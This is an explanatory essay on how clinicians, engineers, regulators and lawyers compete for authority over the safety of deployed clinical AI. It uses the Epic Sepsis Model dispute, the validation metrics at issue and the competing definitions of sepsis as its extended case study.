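# Who decides whether a deployed AI system is safe? Clinicians, engineers, lawyers and regulators as competing authorities

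## What does it mean for a profession to claim authority over AI safety?

Many hospitals run software that reads patients' electronic records and warns staff when someone may be getting dangerously ill. Once this software is in daily use, clinicians, engineers, regulators and lawyers all claim some right to say whether it is safe. They work from different evidence and often disagree about the same product. Deployed AI safety concerns whether an AI system, as people use it in a particular setting, causes or prevents harm. A model can score well in a test and still be unsafe in use, and no single profession has an obvious claim to decide whether it is safe.

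In an invented case, hospital software flags a 71-year-old man, two days after a hip operation, as likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure that infection can set off. The nurse on duty asks whether this man looks ill. The nurse takes his temperature and blood pressure, finds him lucid, and can ignore the warning. A week later, a data scientist at the hospital reviews the alert along with several thousand others and asks how often alerts like it were right. If too few were, the data scientist can retune the system, for instance by raising the score at which it alerts. A reviewer at the device regulator assesses the product rather than individual alerts. The reviewer asks what the manufacturer sells it for and whether the manufacturer has proved that it works, and the agency can prohibit its sale. If the man came to harm, a malpractice lawyer asks, perhaps a year later, whether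 the nurse, the hospital or the manufacturer acted as a reasonably competent one would have, and can sue.

All four can be right at once because they judge different things. The nurse judges one patient, the data scientist many patients, the reviewer a product, and the lawyer a past decision. The nurse may therefore be right to dismiss one alert from a system that does well on average, and the data scientist may be right to keep a system that failed this man. Problems start when someone treats one of these judgments as an answer to the other questions, as when a vendor cites a regulator's clearance to a nurse as a reason to trust tonight's alert.

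### Jurisdiction and its settlements

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott built a general theory of such contests from the history of professions in England, France and the United States. He used "jurisdiction" to mean a profession's recognised right to control a kind of work and judge how well it is done. One profession's control of a task can exclude others, so professions form a system in which a gain for one is often a loss for another. Professions claim jurisdiction in law, in public opinion and in the workplace, and can hold a task in one while losing it in another. For example, a statute may reserve a decision for physicians even though nurses routinely make it in practice.

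Abbott tied these claims to abstract knowledge. A profession shows that a problem belongs to it by being able to "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it", in his words, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people. A profession can classify an event as the kind of problem its own remedies address. If the man with the new hip turns out not to have sepsis, the nurse may call the episode ordinary post-operative fever and the data scientist may call it a false positive. If he does have sepsis and nobody acts, the lawyer may call it negligence.

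Professions compete for full jurisdiction, in which one profession controls the task outright, but not all can have it, and most disputes end in something less. Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues (2011), in *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries*, describe the lesser settlements that Abbott distinguished. Under subordination, the established profession keeps control and other workers work under it. This is the arrangement in a hospital if a committee of physicians chooses the alert's threshold and data scientists only implement it. In a division of labour, two groups control separate parts of the task as equals, so engineers might answer for the score and clinicians for whatever happens after it appears. Advisory jurisdiction, the weakest form, allows one group to interpret or partly modify what another does within the other's territory. For example, a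 hospital's lawyers might press for different wording on an alert that they have no power to switch off. Abbott also described intellectual jurisdiction, where a profession keeps control of the knowledge and lets others do the work, and client differentiation, where rival groups serve different clients.

Countries can divide the same task between professions in different ways. Prescribing medicines was traditionally a doctor's job, but by 2011 seven of the countries that Kroezen and colleagues reviewed had opened it to nurses in some form. Some nurses may assess a patient, diagnose and prescribe independently from a fair range of medicines. Kroezen and colleagues treat this very rare arrangement as full jurisdiction held by both professions. Elsewhere, a doctor diagnoses first and the nurse then prescribes in consultation, which is a division of labour. In other cases, nurses supply named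 medicines under a written protocol, and the team that wrote the protocol holds the intellectual jurisdiction. Doctors remained dominant in most of the countries. Nurses seemed to gain wider powers where reformers wanted efficiency. A pattern across a handful of countries is weak evidence, but it suggests that control of a task may depend as much on what reformers wanted from the change as on who performs the task best.

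The theory has two weaknesses for the present purpose. First, a reassessment of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, concluded that the theory can help predict where professions will contest a jurisdiction but not who will win. Second, the theory covers professions, and a software vendor is a company that employs engineers, physicians and lawyers together and can change a product in many hospitals at once. *The AI of the Beholder* (Scarbrough, Chen and Patriotta, 2024) goes further and treats AI itself as an invader of professional territory. That seems a step too far for a sepsis score, because the claims to authority come from the people who build, buy and run it.

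### How groups argue for a boundary

Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for the arguments by which a group distinguishes its expertise from that of others. One of his cases is John Tyndall, who lectured on behalf of science at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall presented science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, but as abstract and pure when arguing against engineers, whose admirers credited steam power to practical men with little schooling. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, because science has all of these qualities and Tyndall emphasized the ones that suited his argument against each rival. On Gieryn's account, groups argue like this to expand into another's territory, to expel rivals as amateurs or frauds, or to protect their autonomy by placing blame outside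 the group. After a missed case of sepsis, for example, the vendor might blame the way staff used the alert, while the staff might blame the model. *How artificial intelligence is reshaping the autonomy and boundary work of radiologists* (Lombi and Rossero, 2023) reports interviews in which radiologists drew such boundaries against AI by stressing knowledge that goes beyond reading images. An argument that serves as boundary work may still be correct, such as a nurse's objection that a score cannot take in how a patient looks.

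Regulators argue from what Sheila Jasanoff (1990), in *The Fifth Branch*, named regulatory science. *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (Jasanoff, 1993) contrasts it with research science. Researchers look for original and significant findings, publish them, and answer to their peers, and they can wait for more data. Regulatory scientists look for findings that bear on a decision, often from unpublished studies, and work to statutory timetables under political pressure. They answer to legislators, courts and the press, and their evidence has to follow approved protocols and pass a legal test of sufficiency. Jasanoff calls both descriptions ideal types, since real work mixes them. An academic who complains that an agency acted on thin evidence may be applying a research standard, under which waiting does no harm. An agency can harm people by waiting as well as by acting, because waiting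 leaves the current state of the market in place.

### Four unequal claimants

Medicine and law both require a licence to practise, a form of control over entry that sociologists call social closure. *Sociology of the professions*, an article on podiatry, explains that a profession protects its boundaries and status by monitoring and limiting entry. American lawyers also protect their boundaries through Rule 5.4 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which forbids lawyers to share professional fees with non-lawyers and so effectively rules out partnerships with them. *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History* (Nnona, 2006) traces a dispute over this rule, in which accountants wanted to offer legal services through joint firms. The association's own commission recommended relaxing the rule in 2000, but its House of Delegates voted the recommendation down.

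In Abbott's terms, engineers are weak in the legal arena but strong in the workplace. Most software engineering requires no licence, so usually no professional body can strike an engineer off for building a bad sepsis model. But a data scientist with permission to move the model's threshold can change what every nurse in the hospital sees tomorrow, which neither the reviewer nor the lawyer can do.

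Regulators are in nearly the reverse position. Statutes give them the power to prohibit, but they borrow much of the expertise they need to use it. Jasanoff concluded from more than two decades of American experience that agencies need independent scientists to validate their judgement. In two of her cases, agencies responded differently to their advisers. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency judged that Alar, a growth regulator used on crops, posed a significant cancer risk. The agency's panel of outside scientists found all the animal studies behind that judgement flawed, so the agency asked the manufacturer for new ones, which apparently confirmed the danger. By then an environmental group had published an alarming assessment of its own. Although the agency had the legal power to act throughout, it was consumer pressure that led the manufacturer to withdraw the product. The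 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as food and medicines, approved the sweetener aspartame for certain uses even though its expert board wanted more testing for brain tumours. The decision did no apparent damage to the FDA's credibility.

A device regulator also has authority over only part of what makes care safe. Evans, Rosenthal and Bihorac (2026) object in *Reconceiving Safety Regulation for AI and ML Medical Software* that treating clinical software as a medical device makes device regulators responsible for its safety and neglects the physicians, nurses, administrators and overseers of medical practice who must also make care safe. The reviewer in the invented case could approve a sound product but have no say over whether the ward had enough staff to answer its alerts.

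None of the four groups holds a single view. Scarbrough and colleagues found that front-line radiology staff in the English health service tended to see AI as an intrusion, while colleagues in other roles saw it as a complement to their work or a chance to extend it. Nurses and doctors differ in power as well as outlook, and the difference varies by country. Schönfelder and Nilsen (2016), in *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix*, point out that Sweden and Germany both have about three nurses per physician, but Swedish nurses work with a high degree of autonomy while German nurses work under medical authority. A nurse's freedom to dismiss an alert could well depend on the hospital system. Among engineers, the vendor's developers know how the model works, while the hospital's data scientists know the local patients. Lawyers differ according to the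 clients they represent. The scientists whom regulators consult also disagree by discipline. Jasanoff notes that molecular biologists, toxicologists and epidemiologists may differ over what counts as an adequately controlled experiment.

### Sepsis and the clock

Clinicians, engineers, lawyers and regulators have real grounds to disagree about sepsis. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guidelines (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), defines it as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection and estimates about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. The organs fail because the body's response to the infection has gone wrong. Early signs, including fever, a fast pulse and confusion, are common in hospital patients for other reasons, such as a recent hip operation.

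No test settles whether a patient has sepsis. *Sepsis Definitions* quotes the experts who rewrote the definition in 2016, who admitted that there were "no simple and unambiguous clinical criteria" for identifying a septic patient. Physicians may disagree about how likely sepsis is in the same patient.

According to the review article *Sepsis*, the 2026 guidelines recommend immediate antibiotics, ideally within an hour of recognition, for patients in septic shock (where the circulation is failing) and for those who probably or definitely have sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, staff have time for a rapid investigation and should give antibiotics within three hours if they still suspect infection. The one-hour limit runs from recognition, so it doesn't cover any delay before someone suspects sepsis. Prediction software, including the much-disputed Epic Sepsis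 Model, is meant to shorten that delay.

It remains uncertain how much each hour of delay in giving antibiotics for sepsis matters. Early evidence that delay raises mortality came from observational studies, and *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy*, a review of antibiotic choice, describes the relationship as controversial. Unnecessary treatment also does harm. In *Updated sepsis guidelines balance rapid treatment initiation antibiotic stewardship*, the guidelines' lead author, Prescott, told the magazine CHEST Physician that antibiotics deplete healthy gut bacteria, with effects linked to worse outcomes. Professions disagreed about timing before software was involved. According to *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, the US agency that runs the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid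 has its own strict timing recommendations, and several professional societies have objected to rigid deadlines when the diagnosis is in doubt.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

Arguments about sepsis software rely on four measures, which can all be defined with one hypothetical table. Suppose a hospital runs a predictor on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
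|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here only 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for any of these figures, because a system that never raised an alert would classify 950 of 1,000 patients correctly.

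PPV falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the software stays the same. In a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the predictor, still with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, flags 8 of the 10 true cases and 99 of the 990 patients without sepsis. Its PPV drops to 8 in 107, or about 7%, so nurses answer about 13 alerts for each real case it flags. In a unit where 200 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it produces 160 true alerts and 80 false ones, so two alerts in three are correct. Nurses on these two wards could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of the same product.

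Most predictors produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold at which it becomes an alert. If a lower threshold raised sensitivity to 90% and cut specificity to 80% in the first group of 1,000 patients, the system would catch 45 of the 50 instead of 40, but false alarms would double from 95 to 190. Statistics alone cannot settle whether catching five more patients is worth 95 more false alarms. A lawyer acting for one of the five would probably think it is, while a nurse with 235 alerts to answer might disagree.

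The last measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Fifty patients with sepsis and 950 without make 47,500 possible pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the septic patient has the higher score in 42,750 of them, counting any tie as half. AUROC is convenient for comparing models because it does not depend on where a hospital sets its alert threshold or directly on how common sepsis is. For the same reasons, a nurse cannot tell from it how many of tonight's alerts will be false.

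All four measures also depend on somebody having already sorted the 50 patients from the 950. There is no definitive test for sepsis, so that sorting starts as a clinical judgement, which a data scientist then has to turn into a rule that a computer can apply to old records. Changing the rule can change every number in the table, even when the software and the patients are the same.

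## What did the dispute over the Epic Sepsis Model turn on?

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that a sepsis predictor used in hundreds of American hospitals performed far worse than its developer, Epic Systems, had told customers. Epic disputed the finding. Both sides may have calculated their results correctly, but they used different rules to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Changing those rules can change a model's results from good to poor.

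### How version 1 spread

Epic is a Wisconsin company that sells electronic health record software. At the time of the dispute, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reports that Epic built its first sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic released the model in 2018.

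Version 1 is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each input, such as a pulse rate or a laboratory result, by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small during training so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the data. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes and raises an alert when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

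Epic told the news site Fierce Healthcare that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. Hospitals had reasons to want a sepsis model, since federal agencies judge them on sepsis. Researchers had developed many others, but few hospitals had adopted them, while Epic could put its model into the software that nurses and doctors already used. Customers relied largely on Epic's information about how well the model worked. Epic's internal documents, and some results it reported jointly with researchers at other health systems, gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The Michigan researchers described their test as the first independent one.

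### The Michigan study

Karandeep Singh, the senior author, was a physician who held posts in internal medicine, learning health sciences and information science. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, had asked him to chair a committee overseeing its use of machine learning. According to Healthcare Innovation, drawing on a report in Wired, this made him curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools worked. His eleven co-authors included physicians, two registered nurses and people with degrees in engineering and economics. Because Michigan Medicine had a licence for Epic's model, the team could compare the scores with what later happened to each patient, using scores and records that a critic outside the hospital would not have had.

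Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 27,697 adults who had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 of chance. At an alert threshold of 6, the study's figures give this table:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
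|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model alerted on 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, positive predictive value 12%). Singh pointed out that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient. If they responded to every alert, looking for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have to evaluate 109 to find one case.

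The 63% is the share of patient pairs, one with sepsis and one without, in which the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score, but some of the coverage misread it. The newsletter Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the study's federal funder, called it 63% effective at detecting sepsis early (*Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*). At the threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, while a system that never alerted would have classified 93% correctly.

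The study also looked at what the model would have added to the care patients already received. Staff had given timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards, to 660 of the 843 septic patients whom the model flagged. The model might have helped the other 183, who made up 7% of all the septic patients. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported that the model caught 7% of the patients whose diagnosis clinicians had missed, a reading that the paper's wording invites. The true share is around a fifth. About 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed still received timely antibiotics, which leaves roughly 680 whom neither the staff nor the model caught in time. The model therefore flagged 183 of the about 860 patients whom staff did not treat in time.

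### Epic's reply

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) gives the fullest report of Epic's response. Epic objected that the researchers had tested a hypothetical configuration without the tuning that each hospital needs to do first. It said they had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, whereas attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one, with fewer false alarms.

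Epic had a point, since a PPV of 12% describes the model at only one threshold in one health system, but that threshold was realistic. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6, and that Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. A higher threshold would have removed some false alarms, but it could not have raised sensitivity above 33%. It also would not have changed the AUROC, which was the figure that conflicted with Epic's documents.

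In 2023, Epic made the opposite complaint about a different study. It told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most of its customers did, and that this delayed the alerts. Both complaints may be fair, because any threshold has drawbacks. But a vendor that lets its customers choose the threshold can answer almost any bad result by pointing to a setting the testers did not use.

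Epic also interpreted the 183 patients differently, saying that the model, used in real time, would likely have identified these people, who otherwise might have been missed. The study's counts support this, but staff would have had to deal with about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. A retrospective study also can't show whether staff would have acted on the alerts.

Epic responded to the charge of secrecy by saying that customers had complete transparency. Administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could look up accuracy figures on Epic's website for users. This is a reasonable answer to a hospital that wants to inspect what it has installed, but it doesn't address the Michigan team's objection that vendors' performance documents were confidential and had not been peer reviewed.

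Finally, Epic pointed to good results elsewhere. In a preprint from Colorado, the model was more accurate than the health system's existing early warning score. A study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, according to Epic, linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A month later, Epic put that reduction at 22%. One figure may be absolute and the other relative, but Epic's quoted statements do not explain the difference. The Prisma result concerns how patients fared once the model was in use, while the Michigan team tested whether the scores picked out the right patients. A hospital could improve its sepsis care even with a mediocre model if the alerts got staff to respond faster.

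### Two definitions of sepsis

Singh told the university's news service that Epic wasn't wrong. "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," he said.

To fit a model, a developer needs past cases already labelled as sepsis or not sepsis. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid. Singh objected that hospitals, and even services within a hospital, bill differently. Andrew Wong, the study's first author, told MedCity News that the model had essentially learned to identify "which patients will be billed for sepsis", rather than which patients will develop its clinical signs. The Michigan team counted patients as having sepsis if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. It also accepted a diagnosis code, but only with two signs of inflammation and one of organ dysfunction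 within six hours of one another.

The sides also disagreed about when sepsis starts. Epic dated it to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Its model also used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could reflect a clinician's existing suspicion of sepsis.

Suppose the man with the new hip has sepsis, and a doctor suspects it at two o'clock and orders antibiotics. At a quarter past two the model processes the order and the score goes up. A test that includes this score counts it as a success, though the doctor has learned nothing from it. Now suppose no doctor suspects sepsis. Without an order the score may stay low, and the model misses the kind of patient the hospital installed it to catch. If nobody ever diagnoses him, the hospital won't bill for sepsis either, so the developer's data will record him as not having sepsis and the low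 score as correct.

Kamran and colleagues, with Singh among them, measured how much this matters in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. They kept the same model and the same definition of sepsis, and changed only which scores they counted:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
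| Only scores before both the criteria and any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Kamran and colleagues counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which helps doctors judge how ill a septic patient is, as signs of treatment. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers excluded everything after the first order, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Some of the drop may have occurred because the earlier cut-off also gave the model less data.

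The 0.87 in the first row is higher than any figure in Epic's documents, and Kamran and colleagues got it without using billing codes to define sepsis. Timing alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Epic and Michigan, although this does not show how Epic ran its tests. Singh's concession was therefore narrow. Epic's figures may have been accurate for sepsis that clinicians had recognised, but hospitals wanted the model for sepsis that clinicians had not yet recognised.

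### The editorial and the press

In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial that JAMA Internal Medicine published with the study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) called for external validation before hospitals adopted such models widely, because a model that works in one place or period may fail in another. They wrote as physicians and researchers, and two of them also held positions at the journal. They argued that health systems should support data scientists who can do this testing, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. In effect, they were asking hospitals to give data scientists a new authority, modelled on one that physicians already have. They also warned that more complex machine learning might make local validation infeasible, in which case developers would have to publish much more about their models or share code and data.

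Anand Habib, who had seen the alerts in use, described a patient with breathlessness and a fast heart rate from lung disease, for whom the system issued sepsis alerts two or three times a day. He said the alerts left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

As the story spread, Singh asked people on Twitter not to "dunk" on Epic, which he credited with helping other developers run their models inside its records system. But he thought a company that both controlled the platform and built models for it should face more scrutiny.

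*Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a July 2021 investigation by the health news outlet STAT. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify the condition in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals had seen benefits after refining the model, but that took at least a year. These accounts fit both Epic's claim that the model needed tuning and the critics' view that it did not work well as supplied.

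STAT also found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" programme it launched in 2017. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary, that it did not charge for the sepsis model, and that hospitals could qualify with another vendor's model or their own. Still, some hospitals may have installed Epic's model partly for the money, so the number using it is weaker evidence of its quality.

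Some clinicians took Epic's side. Yasir Tarabichi, a critical care physician at MetroHealth in Cleveland, complained in AJMC that journalists had seized on the Michigan study because it confirmed what they already believed about AI in health care. MetroHealth had randomly assigned about 600 patients to standard care with or without the model's alerts. Tarabichi wrote that after five months the hospital thought it unethical to withhold the alerts from other emergency patients, because notifications to pharmacists had sped up antibiotics and improved outcomes. Epic (2021) publicised the result that September. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an interview by Siwicki, the director credited people, process and technology working together and called the warning system "only the first step". That is probably right, but it makes it hard to say how much of the benefit came from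 the model.

### What Epic changed in 2022

Version 2 differs from version 1 in its mathematics, its definition of sepsis and the data it learns from. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 as a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Such a model can learn that a fast pulse means more when blood pressure is also low, which a plain weighted sum cannot do unless somebody adds the combination by hand. But people cannot read it as a short list of weights, so Epic moved towards the complexity that was a concern in the editorial.

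Epic also dropped billing codes as the outcome and trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition from 2016. The new label still depends partly on clinicians. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied Sepsis-3 to hospital records by counting infection as suspected when staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out untreated patients with sepsis.

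In the last change, Epic advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The documents also showed Epic reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders. Epic had said in 2021 that hospitals needed to tune version 1, but retraining can change how the model ranks patients, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor saw this as a retreat from the promise of a ready-made model, writing that Epic "had walked back on its claims" in a passage quoted by the teaching site Ethics Unwrapped.

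Version 2 outperformed version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied in 2026, although more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. Wong's co-authors included Singh, also from the Michigan team, and Tarabichi, who had defended Epic against that team's earlier study.

### Which pressure produced the change?

Version 2 addressed the faults identified in the Michigan study, but the study may not have prompted it. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022) that it had started developing the new model in February 2021, four months before the study came out. If so, the publication did not start the work, though it could have hurried it or influenced the design. Epic might also have heard about the results early, since Michigan Medicine was a customer, but neither Epic's statement nor the university's announcement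 mentions this. Epic said it released the model in August 2022, while Dutta and colleagues give November. Either way, Epic had more than a year after the study appeared to change its plans.

Epic described the redesign as ordinary product improvement. It said that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed version 1, and that doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped choose the definition of sepsis for version 2. Sepsis-3 came after the 2013–2015 data that Epic used to build version 1, but two years before Epic released that version, so its novelty doesn't explain why Epic waited until version 2 to adopt it.

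Customers may have mattered more than any publication in Epic's decision to rebuild the model. Hospital staff were complaining to STAT by July 2021, and some may have complained to Epic well before that. In 2026, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that version 1 had sent so many alerts that doctors tuned them out or hospitals turned them off. That gives a vendor a commercial reason to rebuild its product, even without published criticism. Epic's statement to Becker's does not attribute the new version to complaints or criticism, and it does not mention a regulator. The Michigan study probably affected what Epic put into version 2, since the changes closely match the criticisms, but the public record does not show why Epic began work on that version in February 2021.

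## Why can the same model pass one test and fail another?

In the first half of 2026, three research teams published tests of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model. Their overall AUROCs ranged from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.94, close to a perfect ranking of patients. The hospitals differed, and one team used the model without retraining it on local patients. But much of the spread came from the researchers' choices about which patients to count as having sepsis, whether to evaluate the model once per hospital visit or once for every score, and how late an alert could come and still count as a warning.

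### Three definitions for three jobs

Physicians can judge each patient's chart by hand, as they may for a device submission to a regulator, but a test on 200,000 patients needs a definition that a computer can apply. American researchers mostly use one of three definitions, each written for a different purpose.

Clinical researchers tend to use Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition on which Epic trained version 2. It requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score, which grades how badly organs such as the lungs, kidneys and liver are failing. In hospital records, infection usually counts as suspected if staff took a culture (a sample of blood or another fluid, tested to see whether microbes grow) and gave antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues explain that the experts behind Sepsis-3 wanted to predict which patients with a suspected infection would do badly,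 which is a different task from distinguishing sepsis from conditions that resemble it. *Sepsis in silico* notes the criticism that the criteria may recognise sepsis late. The definition may change again, since Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026) have already studied the effect of SOFA-2, a revised score with new thresholds.

Since October 2015, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public insurance programmes, has required hospitals to report a quality measure called SEP-1. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, a patient has severe sepsis under SEP-1 if three things happen within six hours: staff document a suspected infection, an organ starts to fail, and the patient shows at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or pulse. The moment the patient meets the last criterion is "time zero". Within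 three hours of time zero, staff must measure lactate, take blood cultures and give antibiotics, and they must also give a large volume of fluid if blood pressure is low or lactate is very high.

The CDC wrote the third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to count cases across hospitals and years. It requires a blood culture, organ dysfunction and several days of antibiotics. A long course suggests that the doctors still thought the patient had an infection, so the definition leaves out many people who received only a precautionary dose. Doctors can't use it at the bedside because they don't know on the first day how long the course will last.

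Suppose the invented man with the new hip has a high temperature and a fast pulse at noon. At two o'clock a doctor suspects pneumonia, takes a culture and gives antibiotics. The model raises an alert at three, and at five a blood test shows that his kidneys are failing. Under SEP-1, his sepsis began at five, so the alert came two hours early. Dutta and colleagues dated Sepsis-3 from the first culture or antibiotic, which puts the onset at two and makes the alert an hour late. If the culture then grows nothing and his doctors stop the antibiotics after two days, his case does not count as an Adult Sepsis Event, and by that definition the alert was a false alarm.

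### One set of scores, three results

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, between March and August 2024. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters in the same system. The model ran silently, producing a score every 15 minutes that clinicians never saw, so its alerts could not influence who received a culture or antibiotics. The team then marked the scores from 198,494 encounters against all three definitions:

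| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5,832 (2.9%) | 2,366 (1.2%) | 3,881 (2.0%) |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the alert threshold changes, and the area under it is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. A perfect model has an area of 1.0. A model that assigned scores at random would have an area about equal to the share of encounters that involve sepsis, which is 0.029 under Sepsis-3 and 0.012 under SEP-1.

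The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although its developer trained it on Sepsis-3. SEP-1 may be easier to predict because it relies on signs such as temperature and pulse, which are also inputs to the model. The model's area under the precision-recall curve was highest on Sepsis-3, but about two and a half times as many patients meet Sepsis-3 as meet SEP-1, which by itself raises precision (PPV). Dividing each area by the area expected from random scores puts SEP-1 first again, at about 13 times chance, compared with 8 for Sepsis-3 and 6 for the Adult Sepsis Event. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that the model does best on Sepsis-3 while a hospital's quality office truthfully says it does best on SEP-1.

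Under Sepsis-3, about 29 of every 1,000 encounters involve sepsis. At a threshold of 9, which gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, the model catches 24 of them (82.4%) and misses 5. It also raises false alarms for 187 of the other 971 (19.3%). Staff therefore have to assess 211 patients to find 24 with sepsis, or about nine for each real case. The median warning time was 3.4 hours. A higher threshold would prevent many false alarms, but the PPV never rose above 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

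These results also depend on which patients are among the 1,000. About two-thirds of the encounters were people whom an emergency department treated and sent home, and only about 3 in 1,000 of them had sepsis under Sepsis-3. Most models could rank a patient with a sprained wrist below one with a failing kidney, and many such easy comparisons raise the AUROC. Under Sepsis-3, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only patients admitted through the emergency department were counted. The best-balanced threshold for this group was 18. Per 1,000 admissions, it would catch about 69 of 100 cases and raise about 290 false alarms. Comparing the 0.89 with the 0.63 that Michigan researchers reported for version 1 in 2021 partly means comparing different patients, since the Michigan study covered only people in hospital.

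### The argument over SEP-1

Clinicians have long argued over SEP-1, partly because CMS ties money to it. In *Sepsis Definitions*, three emergency and critical care physicians objected in 2017 that CMS had fixed its definitions too early and that the definitions did not match the evidence. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* lists other worries, including needless broad-spectrum antibiotics, too much intravenous fluid, and staff overlooking another serious diagnosis because they are thinking of sepsis. A blood clot in the lung, a known danger after a hip operation, can cause a fast pulse and failing circulation, as sepsis can, so a team working to a three-hour limit might treat the man for sepsis and miss the clot.

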